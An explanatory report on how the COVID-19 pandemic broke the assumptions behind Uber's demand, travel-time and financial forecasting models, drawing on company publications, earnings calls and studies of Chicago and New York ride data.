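# Distribution shift in deployed forecasting models: Uber and the COVID-19 pandemic

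## What does a demand forecast predict, and what does it assume?

A demand forecast is an estimate of how many people will want a product or service at a given place and time. Companies make most of these estimates with statistical models, which find patterns in past records (Friday evenings are busy, rain brings more orders) and project them forward. The forecasts are accurate as long as the patterns hold. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and the COVID-19 pandemic caused it in many industries at once. In spring 2020, governments told people to stay at home, and much of the commuting, flying and going out that had generated ride-hailing companies' past data stopped within weeks.

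Uber, the American ride-hailing company, is a convenient case because its engineers have written publicly about their forecasting since 2017.

### What Uber forecasts

Uber forecasts trips and visits to its app for small areas of a city. In *Forecasting at Uber*, Smyl and Bell (2018) explain that the company uses these forecasts to direct drivers to busy areas before requests come in. Uber (2017) also reported forecasting supply and demand up to several weeks ahead, with inputs including weather, holidays and news events. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), both current and forecast demand go into surge pricing, the temporary rise in fares when requests outnumber available drivers.

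The supply of drivers needs a separate forecast. In a set of slides, Uber (2018) described driver hours as unpredictable but less volatile than rider sessions, and said it could respond to a coming imbalance by recruiting new drivers or riders or by trying to get more activity from existing ones. At airports, where drivers wait in a queue, Uber estimates the effective length of the queue with one model and how fast riders will empty it with another, using arriving flights, weather and app activity. The driver sees a short, medium or long expected wait and decides whether to join.

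Uber also forecasts travel times. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) describes DeepETT (Deep Estimated Travel Time), a neural network that predicts how long a car will take to cross each of the around 100 million segments in Uber's road map. It makes new predictions every five minutes, for up to three hours ahead. The inputs include recent measurements from drivers' phones, averages over past days and weeks, the time of week, and holidays and events. On roads with little traffic data, the network can give more weight to averages for the neighbourhood or region. Routing software then finds the fastest path and adds up the predicted times along it, and other models turn the total into the arrival time the rider sees. The forecasts also affect the fare.

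Finance teams forecast trips and revenue by city on a scale of months to decide where to spend on promotions, and Uber retrains its financial planning models every month on new data. Engineers also forecast the load on the company's computers, where too little capacity risks an outage and too much wastes money. To decide how much capacity to provide, they need a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and not just a single number, because a wide range requires more spare capacity than a narrow one with the same centre.

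The methods range from simple smoothing formulas to neural networks. In ordinary conditions the networks did well. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, trained one on daily completed trips in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. It took the previous 28 days as input and predicted the next day, with an average error of 5.9% over an eight-month test, against 13.5% for simply repeating the last day's count. (The measure was symmetric percentage error, which scales each miss by the size of both forecast and outcome.)

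### A small model and its assumptions

A much smaller model has the same basic ingredients. Let y(t) be the number of trip requests in one zone during hour t, and let h be the hour of the week, from 1 to 168. The forecast ŷ(t) is

ŷ(t) = s(h) + a · y(t − 168) + b · r(t)

Here s(h) is a fixed amount for that hour of the week, y(t − 168) is the number of requests in the same hour one week earlier, and r(t) is the forecast rainfall in millimetres. y(t − 168) is a lag feature, a past value of the series used as a model input. To fit the model, an analyst chooses the 168 values of s and the numbers a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors over past hours. Setting s and b to zero and a to one gives the "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats last week's value. Smyl and Bell recommend it as a benchmark.

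Suppose that for Friday at 6 p.m. s is 40, a is 0.6 and b is 5, that there were 100 requests last Friday, and that the weather service expects 2 mm of rain. The forecast is 40 + (0.6 × 100) + (5 × 2) = 110 requests. If past forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 10 requests, an 80% prediction interval extends 1.28σ either way, from about 97 to 123.

For that forecast and its interval to be right next Friday, five things must be as they were in the training data:

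- The seasonal shape. The values of s encode which hours are busy and which are quiet.
- The long-run level. In dry weeks the forecasts settle at s/(1 − a), which is 40/0.4 = 100 requests. New data cannot change that number until someone refits the model.
- The effect of each input. A millimetre of rain must still bring five more requests, and a busy Friday must still say as much about the Friday after it.
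- The spread of errors. If σ grows, the 80% interval will contain fewer than 80% of outcomes, even when its centre is right. Uber has noted that the intervals from forecasting algorithms are typically too narrow anyway.
- The way the data are recorded. A count of completed trips depends on drivers as well as riders. Las Vegas lost surge pricing under the COVID-19 state of emergency in 2020, and by Uber's account (the company has an interest in the matter) this left thousands of riders stranded at the airport. Riders who never got a car do not appear in a record of completed trips.

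Some of these assumptions matter more than others. A change in the long-run level pushes every forecast off in the same direction, but the central forecast stays correct if only σ changes.

### Kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs (hour, lag feature, rain) and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, splits into two factors:

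P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each set of inputs occurs. P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given set of inputs, and the fitted model estimates the centre of that distribution. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(X,Y) differs between training and use. A change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both can cause it.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the training years were dry and the next autumn is wet. Rainy hours are now more common, but each brings as many requests as before. The model will still forecast well if its training data contained enough rain to estimate b well. If the data contained only drizzle, the forecast for a downpour is an extrapolation and may be poor.

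In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes. For example, over a year, more employers might let staff work from home on Fridays. There would then be fewer requests at 8 a.m. on a Friday than there used to be, even with the same weather and the same request count a week earlier. More data from earlier years would not help, because the model would only estimate the old relation more precisely.

A structural break is a time when the process generating a series changes, such as the Monday on which a stay-at-home order takes effect. If the break changes the long-run average of the series, it is a location shift. These terms describe when and how a series changes, so they overlap with the other two. In the first week of the order, the lag features still hold ordinary values but requests are low. This is concept drift, because familiar inputs now come with an unfamiliar outcome. From the second week,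 the lag features are low as well, so P(X) has also changed.

Small shifts are routine. Uber retrains DeepETT weekly, and Cirit and colleagues found that its predictions matched observed travel times well on aggregate just after each retraining but drifted away from them over the following week, in directions that varied by city and time of day. Concept drift would explain this, but so would a change in the mix of roads and hours, because the network predicts some better than others. The effect was larger on whole trips than on single segments, because errors in the same direction accumulate when the routing software adds up the segments, while random errors partly cancel. Uber corrected for this with a program that continually compares forecasts with the latest observed times in each city and adjusts for the difference. Cirit and colleagues report that it kept trip-level errors flat even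 on New Year's Eve in New York. The program depends on quick feedback, which Uber gets because a car crosses a road segment within minutes of the forecast. The outcome of a budget forecast for the next quarter isn't known for months.

### New Year's Eve and a first lockdown

New Year's Eve is one of Uber's busiest dates and differs sharply from an ordinary evening. Better forecasts for such dates let the company allocate drivers more efficiently and so shorten riders' waits, as Laptev, Yosinski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time-series extreme event forecasting with neural networks at Uber*. But Smyl, Shanmugam and Laptev (2017), in *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks*, had only a handful of New Year's Eves to work with, each perhaps with a different group of users. So they trained a single network on many cities at once and gave it weather,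 local events and city-level data as further inputs. In tests on five years of daily trips around major holidays, accuracy improved by 2% to 18% over Uber's previous model.

To see why this can work, we can add a term c · N(t) to the small model, where N(t) is 1 on New Year's Eve and 0 otherwise. The best estimate of c is roughly the average amount by which demand on past New Year's Eves exceeded the ordinary forecast, and its uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of nights. Three years of data include three such nights for one city and 24 for eight cities. The 24 nights are not fully independent, and pooling them makes sense only if the cities resemble each other. Zhu and Laptev found some support for this resemblance when they plotted their network's internal summaries of the data, which clustered by day of the week but not by city.

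The estimate remains rough. New Year's Eve had by far the widest uncertainty of the six American holidays that Zhu and Laptev examined, and Smyl and colleagues listed Christmas Day among the hardest to predict. Yu, Ghulati and Eser (2025) mapped drivers' expected earnings in *Enhancing Uber's Guidance Heatmap with Deep Probabilistic Models*, and their model also did worse on holidays until they added holiday information to its inputs.

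A lockdown could be represented by another term, d · L(t), where L(t) is 1 during a lockdown and 0 otherwise. Before the first lockdown, L(t) is 0 in every row of the training data, so every value of d fits equally well and the data cannot be used to estimate it. Pooling data from several cities helps only once one of them has been through a lockdown. Someone could still choose d by judgement, but the forecast would then be only as good as that judgement. Forecasting also requires future values of L(t). The date of New Year's Eve is known years ahead, and the old values of s, a and b apply again by the next week. In March 2020, nobody could have known L(t) for the following summer, or which of the old values would still be right afterwards.

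### What a backtest can certify

Before using a model, forecasters run a backtest, which makes forecasts for past dates using only the data available before them. The analyst trains the model on one stretch of history, forecasts the next stretch, then moves forward and repeats. The training stretch can stay the same length by dropping its oldest data (a sliding window) or grow with each step (an expanding window). A common score is the mean absolute percentage error, the average of |y − ŷ|/y, where y is the actual value and ŷ is the forecast. It is undefined when y is zero and becomes very large when y is small. For example, a miss of 10 trips is a 10% error if there were 100 trips, but a 200% error if there were 5.

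The choice of training window can affect a model's performance. In one test of Omphalos, its backtesting tool for demand forecasts, Uber trained models on 189 days of trips in each of 20 cities, forecast the next 14 days, and then moved forward by 14 days. Because 189 days is only about half a year, a model forecasting New Year's Eve had no data from the previous one. Uber had found that models trained with and without that date differ significantly in performance. It therefore preferred many windows to a single split of the data, and compared models by their median error across cities and windows, with a separate limit on the worst error. The limit is needed because very large errors in a few windows hardly change the median.

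A backtest estimates a model's average error under the past P(X,Y), but the company wants to know the average error under the future P(X,Y). The two are equal only if the distribution stays the same or changes in ways that the historical data includes. For example, a backtest on data that includes several transit strikes can show how a model handles a strike.

The same limit applies to prediction intervals. Zhu and Laptev included "model misspecification", their term for test data that come from a different population than the training data, as a source of uncertainty. They ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and set the interval's width from the variation in its outputs. When they did this only in the part of the network that makes the prediction, their 95% intervals contained 78% of outcomes. Extending it to the part that summarises the previous 28 days raised the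 figure to about 91%, and adding the typical error from a separate four months of data brought it to 95.2%. That result covers only the eight months straight after those four, in the same eight cities, and it relies on a typical error calculated from past data.

*Building a Backtesting Service to Measure Model Performance at Uber-scale* (He, Xiao and Kodavanti, 2020), published on 13 February 2020, presented a new service for testing Uber's financial forecasts. The service could run more than 10 models over more than 20 windows and 200 cities at once, and six models regularly used for that year's budget were already on it. So many windows give a precise estimate of past error, but all of them ended before the first American stay-at-home orders, about a month after publication.

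## How did Uber's demand change, and what is known about its forecasts?

From April to June 2020, the first full quarter after the stay-at-home orders, Uber's gross bookings fell 73% from a year earlier in Mobility (the rides business) and rose 113% in Delivery (mostly restaurant meals). The company's total fell 32% (Uber, 2020). Gross bookings are the total value of rides and deliveries before payments to drivers, couriers and merchants. These changes are at constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates.

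### Two opposite movements in one total

In dollars, Mobility went from $12.2 billion to $3.0 billion and Delivery from $3.4 billion to $7.0 billion. The loss of $9.1 billion and the gain of $3.6 billion left a net fall of about $5.5 billion. That is roughly a third of the old total, but neither business changed by anything like a third. Suppose someone had known the new total in advance and divided it between the businesses in their 2019 proportions. Mobility would have come out at $7.9 billion, more than two and a half times the real figure, and Delivery at $2.2 billion, less than a third of the real one. (This is an illustration. Uber is not on record as having made such a forecast.)

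In terms of the small model, both businesses had a location shift because their long-run levels moved. The measured size of the shift depends on the unit. According to Rev's *Uber UBER Earnings Call Transcript Q2 2020* (2020), which records the call on 6 August, American delivery orders rose by over 80% while their value rose by over 110%. A model used to plan courier numbers should track the number of orders, while one used for budgeting should track their value.

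Demand for Uber rides partly recovered in the months after its low point in April 2020. Michigan Public (2020) reported that demand was 80% below the previous year's at that low point, and that bookings were still down 70% in early June, when several cities also had curfews because of protests. In July, Mobility bookings were down 53%. Very roughly, rides rose from 20% of the previous year's level in April to 47% in July, so a forecast that matched April's level exactly would have needed to more than double three months later.

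Uber's customer base also changed. Its average monthly users fell from 99 million to 55 million, and trips per user, including deliveries, fell by about a fifth. In Delivery alone, monthly users rose 70%, so at least four in ten of them had not been monthly Delivery users a year earlier. Uber had less data on the past behaviour of these people than on that of its regular customers.

### Each city on its own schedule

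On the August call, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the rides business "a tale of 10,000 cities". In Uber's largest American markets, gross bookings were between 50% and 85% below the previous year's. New York was recovering fastest, and San Francisco and Los Angeles were further behind. Bookings were down 35% or less in France, Spain, Germany and some other European countries. In Hong Kong and New Zealand, they had at times exceeded their pre-pandemic peaks. These figures are for the weeks before the call, not the whole second quarter.

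Uber's bookings fell by very different amounts across American cities. A city that was down 50% still had half its bookings, more than three times the share left in a city that was down 85%. This variation made it riskier to pool data from many cities, as Uber's engineers had done for holidays. In the summer of 2020, a single national estimate of the recovery would have been too low for New York and too high for San Francisco. The spread of forecast errors probably grew too, although only Uber has the data to measure that.

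Supply also differed by place, which affects the assumption about how the data are recorded. Khosrowshahi said that fewer drivers were returning to the app in the United States than elsewhere, possibly because of unemployment payments, and that Uber would offer incentives to bring them back. In California, Uber had changed its app in response to a state employment law, and drivers there accepted fewer trips in certain circumstances. In Delivery, orders jumped in many markets when the pandemic began, and Uber had difficulty finding enough couriers. Records of completed orders from those weeks therefore leave out some unmet demand, meaning requests or intended trips that no driver or courier served.

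### Hours, places and riders

Chicago's records show that the pattern of rides changed as well as the volume. A fall in volume alone would be fairly easy to correct for, because an analyst could multiply every old forecast by the same fraction. The city requires ride-hailing companies to report the time, price and approximate start and end of every trip. *What stay-at-home orders reveal about dependence on transportation network companies* (Hanig, Nock and Harper, 2023) uses 13.2 million of these trips, from 1 February to 29 April 2020, to compare the six weeks before the pandemic measures with the six weeks after the city's order of 18 March. The records cover Uber, Lyft and smaller firms together, so the results are not specific to Uber.

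Trips fell 84% between February and April. The busiest hour moved from 6 p.m. to 3 p.m., and the commuting peaks became less pronounced. This breaks the assumption of a stable seasonal shape. Some of the small model's 168 values of s must fall by much more than others, so multiplying them all by the same number can't reproduce the change. Uber had earlier used hourly trips from July 2017, which had a daily and weekly rhythm and busier weekends, as an example of the patterns a forecasting method must be able to represent.

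The geography of trips changed as well as their timing. In February there were 353,000 trips from high-income to low-income areas of Chicago and only 239,000 in the other direction, perhaps because some people took the train or bus one way and a car home. In April the two flows differed by only 8%. Trips also fell sharply in the areas containing the city's two airports, which had been unusually busy. A model that predicts where drivers will be after dropping off their passengers depends on these flows as well as on the number of trips.

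Riders in poorer areas cut back less. Hanig and colleagues divided the city's community areas at the median income, leaving out the airports, and estimated how much the order changed daily trips in each group. Their coefficients imply a fall of about 80% in the richer areas and 55% in the poorer ones. They describe this as a 56% greater decrease in the richer areas, meaning that the share of trips remaining there (about 20 in 100) was 56% lower than the share remaining in the poorer areas (about 45 in 100). The fall for the whole city, 84%, exceeds both, probably because the regression gives a quiet area as much weight as downtown. The same analysis for spring 2019 showed no comparable effect, so the season doesn't explain the result.

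Hanig and colleagues conclude that people in low-income areas depended more on ride-hailing for essential trips because they had fewer private cars and were more likely to have jobs they could not do from home. That is plausible, but the data don't include riders' incomes or the purpose of their trips. For example, a hospital cleaner's trip home from a wealthy district counts as a trip from a high-income area.

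Cities Today's *Post-COVID metropolis and Uber* (2021) summarises a study that Uber commissioned from WXY, an architecture and design firm. The study compared rides in September 2019 and March 2021 in New York, Phoenix, Cincinnati, Waco, São Paulo, London, Johannesburg and Hong Kong. Low-income households appeared to use Uber more consistently than other groups throughout the pandemic. Some areas with many essential jobs, such as those around hospitals and distribution centres, came to be among the largest local sources of trips. The summary gives few numbers, and Uber had an interest in presenting itself as an essential service, but the agreement with Chicago's public records makes the finding more credible.

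A change in the mix of riders can cause concept drift even if each remaining rider behaves as before. For example, a model whose only input is the hour cannot distinguish between an office worker and a nurse who both used to order a car at 8 a.m.

A search found no study that measured how demand changed for pooled rides, in which strangers share a car, although Chicago's records identify these rides. Uber introduced a shared ride that matched only employees of the same company. As a new product, it had no demand history of its own from which a forecasting model could learn.

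Chicago's trip records also became less complete as ridership fell. To protect riders' privacy, the city withholds a trip's census tract (a small statistical district) if no other trip occurred there in the same 15-minute period. With fewer trips, this happened more often, and the share of starting tracts missing from the data rose from 28% in February to 88% in April. To anyone forecasting from the tract-level records, demand would have seemed to disappear from places where people were still ordering cars. Hanig and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using larger areas, where the missing share rose only from 6% to 9%.

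### New York over thirty months

In *Ride-hailing through the COVID-19 Pandemic in New York City*, Chang and Miranda-Moreno (2022) counted the combined daily trips of Uber, Lyft, Via and Juno from 1 February 2019 to 31 July 2021. They estimated the effect of three phases of the pandemic, allowing for weather, holidays and the day of the week.

Their headline result is a drop of 258.2% during the stay-at-home phase. A count of trips cannot fall by more than 100%, and the figure comes from a formula that divides the loss by the new level instead of the old one. The coefficients in the same study imply falls, relative to the period before the pandemic, of about

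- 72% while people were staying at home (11 March to 19 May 2020),
- 46% during reopening (20 May 2020 to 18 April 2021), and
- 28% once all adults could be vaccinated (19 April to 31 July 2021).

Well over a year after the first orders, ride-hailing in New York had still not returned to its old level. The figure for each phase is an average, and the first phase includes several days in March before the city's schools and restaurants closed, so at the lowest point trips had probably fallen by more than 72%.

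The study is also relevant to the assumption that each input's effect stays the same. Chang and Miranda-Moreno fitted two versions of their model to the same trips, one describing the pandemic by its phases and the other by the numbers of new cases and vaccinations. Each additional degree Celsius was associated with 0.6% fewer trips in the version with phases and about 1.7% fewer in the version with cases and vaccinations. The weather data were also the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the model accounts for the pandemic. An analyst who fits one model across the break can therefore mistake part of the pandemic's effect for an effect of temperature, and will then carry the wrong number into later forecasts. The difference does not show that New Yorkers responded differently to warm days in 2020.

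The phases fitted the data better than the case counts did. But the researchers chose the phases' dates afterwards, so the phases have the same drawback for forecasting as the lockdown variable L(t).

### What had returned by 2026

In August 2020 investors wanted to know whether people who worked from home would ever commute again, and Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the bank RBC, asked Khosrowshahi directly. He answered that the company had been "desperately looking for trends" that would make the future different from the past, and had found none (Fortune, 2020). In Hong Kong, New Zealand and Sweden, rides for commuting and for social occasions had already passed their earlier levels, although airport rides had not. On the same call Khosrowshahi said that he expected much of the change in Delivery to outlast the pandemic. He was in effect treating the change in rides as temporary and the change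 in Delivery as lasting, a judgement that forecasters have to make after any break.

The evidence for the first half was limited to a few places that had recovered early. Fortune (2020) reported in November that revenue from rides was still down 53% in the third quarter and that the United States was holding back the global recovery, though rides were increasing in some cities as people returned to commuting. In the study Uber commissioned, ridership was still 50% to 70% of its April 2019 level in nearly every city, while private driving had fully recovered in most.

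By 2026 both businesses were far larger than before the pandemic. The table compares the same quarter in three years, which removes ordinary seasonal differences. The 2026 totals are from Uber (2026), and International Business Times' *Uber Revenue Climbs 12% to $14.2 Billion* gives the split between the businesses.

| April to June | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility gross bookings | $12.2bn | $3.0bn | $29.0bn |
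| Delivery gross bookings | $3.4bn | $7.0bn | $27.5bn |
| Total, including freight | $15.8bn | $10.2bn | $58.0bn |
| Mobility's share of total | 77% | 30% | 50% |
| Monthly users | 99m | 55m | 208m |
| Trips, including deliveries | 1.68bn | 0.74bn | 3.87bn |

Rides recovered, at least in dollars, but the 2019 balance between Mobility and Delivery had not returned by the third quarter of 2026. Mobility regained its lead without a fall in Delivery's bookings, and in that quarter the two were nearly equal, at $29.5 billion for Mobility and $28.5 billion for Delivery (Uber, 2026).

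It is much harder to say how much of the difference from 2019 is due to the pandemic. Mobility bookings grew 2.4-fold in seven years, or about 13% a year. If they would have grown at 13% without the pandemic, it made no difference to the 2026 total. If they would have grown at 18%, the 2026 total is about 25% lower than it would have been, and if at 8%, about 39% higher. These rates are illustrative, since nobody can observe how fast bookings would have grown without the pandemic. The same problem applies to Delivery, whose bookings were already growing 54% a year in the first quarter of 2020, most of which came before the lockdowns.

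Gross bookings also changed for other reasons. They rise with prices, and bookings per trip went from about $9.40 to $15.00, partly because the mix of rides, meals and freight changed. Uber closed its delivery business in India and several other countries, so Delivery's growth in the second quarter of 2020 was 113% with those markets included in the comparison and 122% without them. In July 2020 Uber agreed to buy Postmates, a delivery company with bookings of about $4 billion a year. Such an acquisition raises Uber's bookings even if no customer behaves differently. More recently, most of the growth in trips has come from additional users. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of users was 14% higher than a year earlier, and monthly trips per user were 2% higher.

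It is less clear whether the old pattern of days and places returned than whether the volume did. In late 2024, Transport Topics' *Uber Shares Slump on Muted Bookings in US Rides Business* reported stronger growth on weekdays than at weekends, because of business rides, and an expansion into suburban areas around the world. The weekday growth fits with a partial return of commuting, but it doesn't show whether Mondays and Fridays regained their old share. The suburban expansion was Uber's own decision and would have changed where trips took place even without a pandemic. Uber's headline results report users, trips and bookings by business, with no breakdown by weekday or neighbourhood, and a search found no newer evidence on either point. An engineer at Uber could answer both questions from the trip records. Until then, the old values of s are a poor default even where the total has recovered.

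### The public record on the forecasts

All of these figures measure changes in demand, not forecast error. A forecaster who expected the 73% fall in bookings would have had no error, and a model that gives heavy weight to the last few days would have followed part of the fall within a week or two. Uber's staff may also have refitted the models, overruled them or switched some off. Calculating the error requires the forecast, the date Uber made it, and the outcome for the same place and period. Uber has published parts of the outcome, but its forecasts for 2020 do not appear to be public.

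A search for statements by Uber or its staff about forecasting in 2020 and 2021 found only material from before the pandemic. Uber had reported its forecast errors around major holidays, and its backtesting service for financial forecasts was in use by February 2020, so someone at the company probably measured the forecast errors in spring 2020. A talk or interview that the search missed may give those figures. DoorDash, a competitor in food delivery, wrote publicly that the pandemic had made its demand models less accurate and that it had to retrain them. This does not show how large Uber's errors were, because Uber's largest business at the time was shrinking while DoorDash's was growing.

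In 2020, Uber talked to investors mostly about preparation. Khosrowshahi said on the August call that the company had been planning since May for an uneven recovery that would vary by place, and that his job was to have it ready for any scenario. Nelson Chai, the chief financial officer, expected Uber to keep 22% to 24% of Mobility bookings as revenue in the following quarter, by the company's adjusted measure. He said the result would depend largely on how fast the United States recovered relative to other countries. Because this range is a share of bookings, it doesn't show how many rides Uber expected.

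Investors can check some of Uber's later forecasts against its results. When Uber reported its results for the second quarter of 2026, it predicted third-quarter gross bookings of $58.25 billion to $60.25 billion, and the actual figure was $59.8 billion. Management made this forecast for the whole company over three months, during a period of steady growth. Such a forecast can be right even when the forecasts for individual cities or businesses are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

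## Why do forecasts still look plausible after the assumptions fail?

A fitted model is a formula with fixed numbers in it, and it returns a forecast for any inputs, whether or not those numbers still describe the world. The numbers come from old data, so the forecasts tend to resemble that data. They stay within the usual range, rise on Friday evenings and come with a prediction interval of the usual width. Someone who checks a forecast by comparing it with a normal week will often find nothing wrong.

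At least four mechanisms can make forecasts look plausible after their assumptions fail, and a single model can have several of them. The ride counts used to explain them are invented.

### A return to the old average

In dry weeks, the small model's forecast for Friday at 6 p.m. is 40 plus 0.6 times the previous Friday's count. Rearranged around its long-run average, the same model is

y(t) = m + a · (y(t − 1) − m) + noise

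where t counts weeks, m is 100 requests and a is 0.6. The forecast is everything except the noise, which averages zero. It keeps 60% of last week's distance from the average and drops the other 40%. That suits ordinary disturbances. After a storm that cut requests to 80, the forecast for the next Friday is 88.

If a stay-at-home order lowers the true average to 30 and requests settle there, the forecast for the next Friday is 100 + 0.6 × (30 − 100) = 58. The count for that Friday isn't available yet, so the model uses 58 in its place and forecasts 74.8 for the Friday after. The next three forecasts are 84.9, 90.9 and 94.6. On a chart, the forecasts form a smooth recovery that flattens out near the old level, much like one a person might draw. A week later, the new count is again about 30, and the model forecasts the same recovery starting one week later.

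The size of the miss takes two lines of algebra. Call the new average m′. After the break, requests follow m′ + a · (y(t − 1) − m′) + noise, while the forecast is still m + a · (y(t − 1) − m). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = (1 − a) · (m′ − m) + noise

Last week's count cancels out. The average error is 0.4 × (−70) = −28, where the minus sign means that the forecast is too high, and it stays at −28 every week until someone changes m or a. This is true even while demand is still on its way down. If requests first drop to 72, the model forecasts 83.2 for the following week, but the outcome averages 55.2. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, observed that after a shift of this kind, forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. (If requests fall all the way to 30 in a single week, the first miss is 70 and the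 later ones are 28.)

*Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) derives the error for any number of steps ahead. For h weeks it is (1 − a^h) · (m′ − m), which is −44.8 at two weeks and approaches the full −70 as h grows. An outdated average therefore causes a larger error in a budget forecast for the next quarter than in a forecast for next Friday.

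Econometricians call models that pull forecasts back to a long-run average "equilibrium-correction models", and David Hendry counts almost all regression equations among them. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, credits Michael Clements and Hendry with showing, in work from 1998 and 1999, that forecasts from these models are not robust to abrupt changes in the average, known as location shifts. Their theory focuses on these shifts because other changes of similar size do less damage. Suppose that a fell from 0.6 to 0.3 but the average stayed at 100. The forecasts would be less accurate in any given week, but the misses would cancel out over time, because demand would be above 100 about as often as below it. Knowing the true causes of demand doesn't protect against a location shift, since the model in the example was exactly right until the day of the order.

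Hendry illustrated how large the problem could be with numbers close to those for British money holdings. In his model, a tenth of the gap to the long-run average closes in each period, and the typical error is 1.5%. After a large shift in the average, the forecast for the next period is off by 5%, more than three times the typical error. At long horizons the error approaches 50% of the money stock. Forecasters can easily see the next-period error once the outcome is known, but they can't detect it from the forecast alone.

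A forecast of recovery may also turn out to be partly right, which makes the fault harder to recognise. Demand for rides did recover after April 2020, but more slowly than the small model predicts. The model's speed of recovery depends on a, which an analyst estimated from storms, concerts and other disturbances that pass within weeks. The model shrinks an 80% shortfall to 48% in one week, while Uber's rides took about three months to make a slightly smaller recovery.

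The same pull can occur between places. Before the pandemic, Airbnb's forecasts for destinations with little data drew on data from destinations with long, stable histories. Then destinations where demand used to move together recovered at different speeds. Katz, the head of Airbnb's finance data science, writes in *How we knew COVID was over* that the model pulled markets toward an average that no longer described any of them. If one city has 80% of its old demand and another has 20%, the average of 50% would be believable for either city but wrong by 30 points for both.

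### The right total, divided in the old proportions

Companies often forecast a total first and then divide it among places, hours or types of trip. According to *Single level approaches*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, the two most common ways of doing this both use historical proportions. Suppose a city used to have 10,000 trips a day, of which 40% were commuting trips, 30% evening trips and 30% for other purposes. The total falls to 3,000, and the company forecasts it perfectly.

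| Type of trip | Old share | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 40% | 1,200 | 600 | +600 |
| Evening | 30% | 900 | 300 | +600 |
| Other | 30% | 900 | 2,100 | −1,200 |
| Total | 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The absolute errors add up to 2,400, or 80% of the 3,000 trips. This sum counts each misplaced trip twice, once where the forecast is too high and once where it is too low, so the forecast puts 1,200 trips in the wrong category. A company that used this forecast to position drivers would have too many near offices in the morning and too few near places such as hospitals in the afternoon.

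The total cannot reveal that the shares of its categories have changed. If N is the total, p the old share of a category and q its new share, using the old share gives an error of N · (p − q) in that category. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the errors add up to zero. Using the previous year's proportions to split Uber's 2020 bookings between rides and deliveries gives large errors that cancel in the same way.

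New data correct the shares slowly. OTexts gives two formulas for historical proportions, and the first averages the daily or monthly shares. If commuting made up 40% of trips for eleven months and 20% in the twelfth, this formula gives a share of 38.3%. The second formula divides the average number of commuting trips by the average total. It gives 39.5%, because a month with few trips has less weight. The second formula looks more precise because it counts every trip equally, but it responds even more slowly to a collapse in demand. OTexts notes that forecasts from historical proportions tend to be less accurate at the lower levels than forecasts that start from the individual series, because the proportions change over time.

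A recovery in total demand can mislead forecasters further if they assume that the old pattern has also returned. Before the pandemic, Zipcar, a car-sharing company in Boston, had invested in a system that placed its vehicles where and when it predicted demand. In Fortune (2021), its representative Dumlao described the sudden return of driving as a shock and said the types of drives were "very different". A forecaster who looked only at the number of drives would have missed the change in type.

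The new shares may not be stable either. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) studied two sets of Airbnb shares during the pandemic. The split of fees by lead time (roughly, how long after a booking the company recognises the fee) kept moving in one direction, while the split of bookings by length of stay shifted and then partly shifted back. A single switch from old shares to new ones would not have described both patterns. A separate correction for each past period could not be used to forecast because, as Katz points out, it is undefined for future periods.

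### Trees that average old outcomes

A regression tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions. For a demand forecast, the first question might be whether last Friday's count was below 80, and the next whether rain is likely. The prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf. Regression trees are popular because they handle complicated combinations of inputs with little preparation.

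A tree's forecast is an average of training counts, so it cannot fall outside their range. Suppose that Friday counts in the training data ran from 60 to 140, and that the leaf for "last Friday below 80" contains Fridays with 60, 70, 80 and 90 requests. The tree predicts their average, 75, for any case in this leaf. After demand falls to 30, each new Friday belongs to this leaf, and the forecast is 75 every week. It would still be 75 if last Friday's count were 5. The small model's forecast at least changes with the input, from 58 after a count of 30 to 43 after a count of 5.

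A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, has the same limit. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give a short proof. Each tree's prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes, so the forest's prediction is one as well:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Because the weights are never negative and add up to one, the forecast always lies between the lowest and highest training outcomes. Zhang and colleagues encountered this limit with corn yields in Iowa, which tend to rise over the years as farming improves. A random forest could not forecast a record harvest, and its typical error for 2015 was slightly more than 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression. The researchers also blamed hot, dry years with weather outside the range of the training data.

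Steady growth is enough to cause large errors. In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, Martínez and Frías (2026) forecast 23,000 yearly series from M4, a public forecasting competition. In about 76% of them, the values to be forecast went outside the historical range. As a benchmark, they measured the average error from repeating the last value in the historical data. A plain tree's average error was 7.9 times as large. When the tree predicted the difference between the next value and the average of the last five, the ratio fell to 3.4. The tree still could not predict a difference outside the range of past differences. If those ran from −30 to +30 and recent demand averages 30, it can forecast values from 0 to 60.

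That result concerns trends. A break is a harder test in one respect, because the series can leave its old range overnight. Whether it does depends on how finely the data are divided. A city's total may fall below anything in the records, but the count for a single zone at 4 a.m. has been zero many times before. The tree's limited range therefore doesn't prevent it from predicting the zone's count, although its averages may still be too high.

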